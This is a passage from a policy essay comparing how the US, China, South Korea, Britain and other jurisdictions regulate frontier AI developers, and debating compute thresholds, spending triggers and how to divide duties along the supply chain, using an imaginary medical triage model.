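The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to limit such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. Congress can override ("preempt") state law, and the White House has since asked it for a single national policy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*.

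In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that used the distinction between models and applications to divide power between the federal government and the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years but let states regulate how people use and deploy models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three states' laws on frontier developers. Colorado's law on automated decisions would have been more likely to survive because it concerns use.

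This division makes some sense, because a developer releases the same model in every state and 50 sets of training rules would be wasteful, whereas states already license hospitals and enforce employment law. But the division would also remove the only American laws that impose these duties on developers, and their replacement would be only as good as the law Congress passed. California and New York have already made a smaller concession by allowing the state to accept a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, though New York would still get copies of the reports.

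Obernolte and Trahan revised their proposal after criticism. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the resulting FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits but still wanted changes.

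On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Even so, a company that would be subject to the law was proposing to let courts block a model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

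Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### China, South Korea and Britain

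China also has leading developers, but its main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. The rules took effect in August 2023 and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. All providers are responsible for what their services generate, including whether it respects "core socialist values".

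These duties attach to a service but extend to the model behind it. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, and if its service produces illegal content, it must take steps such as retraining the model. China's rule therefore shows that a government can influence training by regulating services. However, the rule was designed largely to control information, and it has gaps where the danger does not come from a public chatbot. It would not cover Larch if a Chinese developer kept it in-house, and it does little for a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model's weights.

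South Korea's AI Basic Act attaches duties to both uses and systems. Companies that supply AI for "high-impact" purposes such as medical care, hiring or lending have duties because of that use. Separate safety duties apply to the most powerful systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, a system qualifies only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have severe effects. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore not face these safety duties in South Korea, although the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk.

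The Korean act has no general duty to report serious incidents. Only voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies include such reporting, although in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on further rules for the largest models. The act's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Britain has kept to the approach it chose in 2022, in which regulators for medicine, finance, competition and other fields apply their existing powers to AI. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later it had not enacted them. Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on a model's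 developer.

Britain's AISI has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Most governments are in a weaker position than those of the United States and China because nobody trains the most capable models on their territory. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They included only jurisdictions that were not home to a developer that had trained a model above SB 53's threshold. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold.

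Five researchers searched official texts for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, noting who had the duty, when it applied, whether the document was legally binding and how firmly it was worded. AI models proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. By 30 July 2026 they had recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences, where a full search found nothing on a subject.

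Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The other 297 were in guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

The researchers also classified 127 prohibitions by what they targeted. Ninety banned a use of AI, 24 banned a capability and 13 banned a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses were legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Many of the capability bans came from ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates.

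Rules on testing have even less legal force. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation the study found, only six were in binding law. It concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, although its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's act as applying to developers. That article asks suppliers of high-impact AI to try to have it verified in advance, which is much weaker than the EU's duty to test. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results.

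A law with many short sections produces more records than one with a few long ones, so the ratio of 90 to 24 partly reflects how legislators draft laws. Some of the categories come from the EU's AI Act, which made the EU more likely to score well. The counts also exclude defence and national security.

A non-binding document can still have force. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

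That example also helps explain the pattern. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they had anything to do with AI. A bank supervisor can add AI to its instructions without waiting for a new statute, because it already has a list of banks and the power to inspect them. It has no such relationship with a developer in San Francisco. The older rules also still require reports only for the events they were written to cover, so if a model fails without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it.

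Schwab and colleagues offer this reliance on older institutions as a hypothesis, and it can't be the whole explanation. The EU has no leading developer either, yet it regulates American developers by setting conditions for selling in its market of about 450 million people. South Korea does something similar with a much smaller market. Imposing duties on developers is harder when they train their models abroad, but still possible.

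### Should these countries stick to deployment?

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, thinks countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's attempt to set rules for the world has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. The United States sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity and will not let international agreements bind it. European privacy law was able to spread abroad partly because few politicians cared about it at the time, whereas AI now gets much political attention.

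According to the study, most of these countries have already done what Leicht recommends. Their rules mostly concern government purchasing, public services, online platforms and financial companies. The researchers regard this as a different design, not a failed attempt to copy the EU. They add that a country could do more without an international agreement, for example by giving its evaluation body the power to act on its findings.

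Leicht's point about delay looks weaker now that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk applications but not those for models. The worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the Commission has so far only sent requests for information. It is also unclear how much EU rules change models elsewhere. One argument in the study is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans. The opposing argument is that the EU's Code of Practice calls for safeguards in the model itself, and a separate version for each market would be expensive.

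The study is good evidence about what governments can do. Rules on deployment are feasible almost anywhere because they use existing powers. So far, the governments that have imposed duties on developers either host them, as California does, or can set conditions for entering their own markets. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with binding duties to assess and test models, but none of the bills had passed by the end of July.

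The study recorded what documents require, but did not measure whether companies comply or whether anyone is safer, so its findings are not evidence that rules on deployment work better. A government may regulate hospitals and banks because that is where the danger lies, or because they are the only organisations it can reach. It may also be relying on another government's rules. Switzerland had only one relevant document in the study, which an expert reviewer attributed to the country's reliance on the EU's law. That is a reasonable choice for Switzerland, but it works only because the EU wrote its own law.

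## Should the law target the company, or divide duties along the supply chain?

California, New York and the EU all use training compute to decide which models face their strictest rules. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should instead target companies, based particularly on how much they spend. Other researchers would divide duties among the companies that turn a model into a product. The two ideas are compatible, since lawmakers could use spending to decide which companies a law covers and then divide duties among those companies.

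### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general models counts, meaning models trained on extensive and varied data with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. A bank could therefore spend any amount on fraud-detection software without being covered. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and a legislature could count computing costs alone or combine several tests.

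Under an entity-based rule, the duties could apply to everything risky that the company does, including its security and its own use of its models. Nobody would have to decide which updates create a new model. A developer might report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. It might also report any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not the decision produced a "new" model.

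Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models and are easier for legislators to follow. Start-ups would be exempt, and regulators could concentrate on a few firms.

### What training compute misses

Supporters of a compute trigger also usually argue that it is narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so everyone below the threshold avoids the regulatory burden.

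But small models can be very capable, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed. Within months, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A customer may also get much more from such a model by paying for an hour of thinking time instead of a minute, although its training compute is the same.

Developers can also split a task among many small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, which suggests that a group's abilities deserve attention separately from those of its members.

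It can also be hard to decide what counts toward a threshold. The EU's guidelines settle some questions about artificial training data, but others are harder. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states might disagree about whether the successor counts.

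The worry that a fixed threshold will become too broad also looks justified. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also make smaller models that inherit much of a large one's ability. The threshold may therefore cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

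This can happen even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that computation costs developers money, so they have a reason to use less of it anyway. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that most laws on advanced models are based on the idea that larger initial training runs are the main source of new abilities, which reasoning models had already weakened.

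The Institute for Law & AI defends compute thresholds by arguing that laws routinely draw lines through continuous quantities and that legislators can update the numbers. That answers the complaint that 10^26 is arbitrary, but updating the number does not help if training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do.

A law could apply to developers whose models have dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Their objection is strongest where the developer does all of the testing, and it would be weaker if an outside body had a right to test models.

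### Risks that belong to no single model

Some dangers come from how a company runs itself. It might fail to protect a secret training method, which a hostile government could steal and use to build powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. A rule that requires only tests on finished models would address none of these failures.

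Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Both might pass if tested separately, but the agent could query the weaker model for that information.

They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law regulates many financial institutions as companies. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve drugs one at a time. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and people keep finding new ways to attack it, while an open-weight model is more like the drug, because its developer no longer controls the copies.

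The financial comparison supports a mixture of rules. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies financial rules by whether they constrain a single activity or a combination of activities. A limit on a mortgage relative to the value of the house constrains one activity. A capital requirement constrains a combination, because it ties how a bank funds itself to the risks of its lending. Banks need the second kind of rule because they often fail through such combinations, such as making long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. Borio and colleagues prefer rules on an activity when it can cause a crisis by itself and regulators can control it without considering the rest of the company. They also think the two kinds of rule can reinforce each other.

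By this test, weak security and dangerous combinations of models are reasons to place duties on the whole company. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever else its developer does, so a duty to test that model makes sense too. Bank regulation also gives little support for exempting smaller companies altogether. Banks generally must hold a minimum amount of capital, and those whose failure would threaten the whole system must hold more.

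A law can impose duties on a whole company without using a spending trigger. California's SB 53 uses a model's training compute as its trigger, but also covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting compute.

### Small developers, copies and accounts

The $1 billion figure would exempt some important developers. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reports that observers often regard Zhipu and MiniMax as two of China's leading language-model companies. In 2025, MiniMax had revenue of 539 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan, which together suggest total spending of roughly $350 million. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan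 and a loss of 4.72 billion yuan, which suggests spending of just under $800 million. Neither company seems to have reached $1 billion, even with sales and administration included. Both also had far less than the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

A lower figure would cover them, along with more start-ups that pose little risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that people disagree about whether it is worse to burden a safe company or to miss a dangerous one, and that better audits can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

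Suppose a start-up spends $40 million a year and trains a small model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. A $1 billion spending trigger would exempt the start-up, and so would a compute trigger if the training run was small enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks in a world full of such models, so rules for those companies would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem. They suggest, among other things, massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also say a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but they would want to draft such a rule cautiously. The European Commission already has a similar power to cover a model below the EU's compute threshold.

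Another weakness is that a spending trigger can impose duties on a rich developer before it publishes a model's weights, but not on a criminal who downloads them. It would also do little if many companies caught up with the leaders, which Caputo thought might happen if larger training runs stopped yielding gains and chips became cheaper. Regulators might then have to track important new techniques instead of individual companies. In 2025, however, three developers still received nearly nine-tenths of what businesses spent on hosted models.

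Spending can also be hard to audit. A developer might use chips that its parent company bought years ago, get discounted computing from an investor, or employ engineers who divide their time between research and ordinary products. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide large parts of their work if the rules left out repeated or abandoned training runs. Still, auditors could start with the financial accounts that companies already keep for investors and tax authorities.

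A company might also split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and employment law already have tests for treating related companies as one. An attempt would probably be obvious, because so few firms could plausibly be at the forefront of AI.

### Who can prevent the harm at least cost?

Even a good trigger doesn't settle what each company should do. A useful principle is to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost and has the information to do so. Lawyers associate the cost test with Guido Calabresi, whose 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* called the party that meets it the "cheapest cost avoider". The cost includes finding the problem as well as fixing it.

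Suppose 200 hospitals use triage tools built on an imaginary model, Larch, and Larch recommends the wrong dose of a common drug. Its developer could correct this for $1 million. If each hospital spent $20,000 to catch the mistake, they would spend $4 million in total, so the duty belongs with the developer. But suppose one hospital's intake form has no question about pregnancy. That hospital can add the question for very little, whereas the developer would have to inspect 200 hospitals to find the problem.

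The software firm that built the tool sits between them.

| | Larch's developer | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can test | General medical knowledge, and rare faults over a very large number of runs | The finished tool, on records of past emergencies | Whether the rankings matched what its own patients turned out to need |
| Knows | How it trained Larch, what it has changed since, and what other customers have reported | Which instructions and patient data the tool gives Larch | Who its patients are and how its nurses use the ranking |
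| Can fix | Faults in Larch, for every customer at once | Instructions, missing warnings, and the choice of model | Staff training, and when nurses should overrule or switch off the tool |

If the tool underrates chest pain in women, the hospital is likely to see the pattern first, but it can't tell whether the cause is the tool's instructions or Larch. The software firm can investigate by changing the instructions or trying another model. If the fault is in Larch, only the developer can correct it for everyone. The law should therefore require the hospital to monitor results and report problems, the firm to test the tool and investigate reports, and the developer to repair shared faults and warn its other customers. The developer should also have to tell the firm when it updates Larch, so that the firm can test the tool again.

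The answer changes if the firm downloads Larch's weights and runs its own copy. The developer can still publish a correction but can't install it, so the duty to install it moves to the firm. The answer also depends on the harm. A hospital has no practical way to stop a stranger from using Larch to plan a biological attack, but the developer can test before release whether Larch is able to help with one.

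Dividing duties has its own weakness, because each party can blame the others. Anthropic and its critics, for example, have disagreed about whether application developers should fix a risk in the protocol that connects agents to other software. A law could reduce this problem by holding one party responsible unless it shows that the fault lies elsewhere. For the triage tool, that party should probably be the software firm, because it chose the model and sells the finished product.

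Under this principle, a spending trigger can also leave a gap. If Larch's developer spends $700 million a year in total, a law with a $1 billion threshold would not require it to tell the software firm anything. Duties to share information should therefore cover smaller developers too, as they do in the EU.

### Companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a "downstream developer" as any company or individual that trains someone else's model further or adds software that alters what it can do. The firm behind the triage tool might qualify, but a hospital that used the tool unchanged would not.

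Such changes can take little compute and still have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test results more than using five times the training compute would have. Further training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run, so it would not trigger the EU's one-third rule. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. In one experiment, further training on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe.

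A company that modifies a model may not know enough about the original to see what it has damaged, and the original developer cannot predict every change, so neither can deal with the effects of modification alone. Regulating everyone who modifies models would also be difficult because there are so many of them. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

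Williams and colleagues compare three policies:

- **Rules for those who modify models** would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous change. They would also burden small companies, some of which lack the access needed to comply.
- **Rules for the original developer** could require it to test likely changes, vet customers or limit further training. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and a cautious developer might forbid useful changes.
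- **Voluntary guidance and ordinary liability** would avoid a large new regime, but might not give companies enough reason to be careful.

They recommend guidance now, and say any government that regulates original developers should require them to plan for modifications. Governments should add duties for some downstream developers only if serious risks remain. Those duties would apply if a law already covered the original model and the downstream company either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason, such as a warning from the original developer, to think its change could create an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register, then show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had brought the risk under control.

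This seems better than a test based only on computation, because removing a model's refusals can take very little computation. A regulator could act against a company that openly published a version of a powerful model without its safeguards, although a criminal would not register. Verifiable cases of harm from modified models have so far been "surprisingly scarce", according to Williams and colleagues, possibly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused the damage.

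### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Putting a duty on one company can change how much effort another makes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model, such as the triage firm. It has five steps:

1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies.
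2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its safety level, *a*.
4. The specialist adapts it and can raise the safety level to *b*.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either company has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *b*. Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. If the developer's share of revenue is *s*, the payoffs are:

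developer = *s* × *b* − *a*²

specialist = (1 − *s*) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

The table applies these formulas with revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level (*a*) | Final safety (*b*) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
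| 1.00 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the specialist must reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will make up the difference, and the final product is slightly less safe than without the rule. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any split of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will make the product less safe.

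A strict rule on the specialist does not backfire in this example. At 1.00, the specialist will drop out unless the developer contributes something. But the specialist makes no profit, so any extra cost would drive it out of the market.

With suitable rules for both, the product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both companies earn more. An informal promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had raised its model's safety to 0.50, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25. The law gives each company reason to trust that the other will do its part.

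The game illustrates how incentives could reduce safety, but it does not measure the effect of any real law. It assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer skips, which is plausible for a missing warning but much less so for a rare fault inside the model. It also assumes that both companies obey the rules. A weak rule in one industry might not lead a developer with thousands of customers to lower its standards. However, in another example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. For the triage tool, the result suggests that a modest testing duty on the software firm could let Larch's developer do less safety work unless the law also gave the developer a duty.

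### Is AI a product at all?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht doubts that lawmakers should start from the finished product. He advised countries without a leading developer to focus on deployment, but for advanced AI in general he prefers rules on the companies that build it and on inputs such as data and computing power.

One of Leicht's reasons is that product rules handle trade-offs badly. The same knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children could help a criminal. An agency that deals only with fraud or biological weapons will see one of the model's dangers and few of its benefits. As AI spreads, more agencies will add their own demands, and he thinks the EU's AI Act already shows the resulting confusion. Drug regulators do weigh benefits against harms, but they usually consider particular medical uses, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of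 unrelated ones.

Product law is also hard to apply to autonomous agents. It usually depends on whether the maker sold something defective or the user misused it, which is harder to determine when an agent works for many people at once or acts on very vague instructions. Product rules also miss harms that no single product causes. Leicht gives the example of smartphones and teenagers' mental health. If phones did cause a decline, it came from millions of devices and many apps together, so reviewing the first iPhone would not have prevented it. And a product rule may not apply to a model that its developer never releases.

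These are good reasons not to rely on product rules alone, but they count less against a narrow duty on a company that sells a tool for a known purpose. The triage firm knows what its tool is for, and testing it on emergency records does not restrict what Larch can do for anyone else. Leicht accepts that moving away from close control of AI's outputs would allow some preventable harm, including scams and lost jobs. Emergency room patients have no reason to accept preventable harm when the firm can find many of the tool's mistakes before a hospital buys it.
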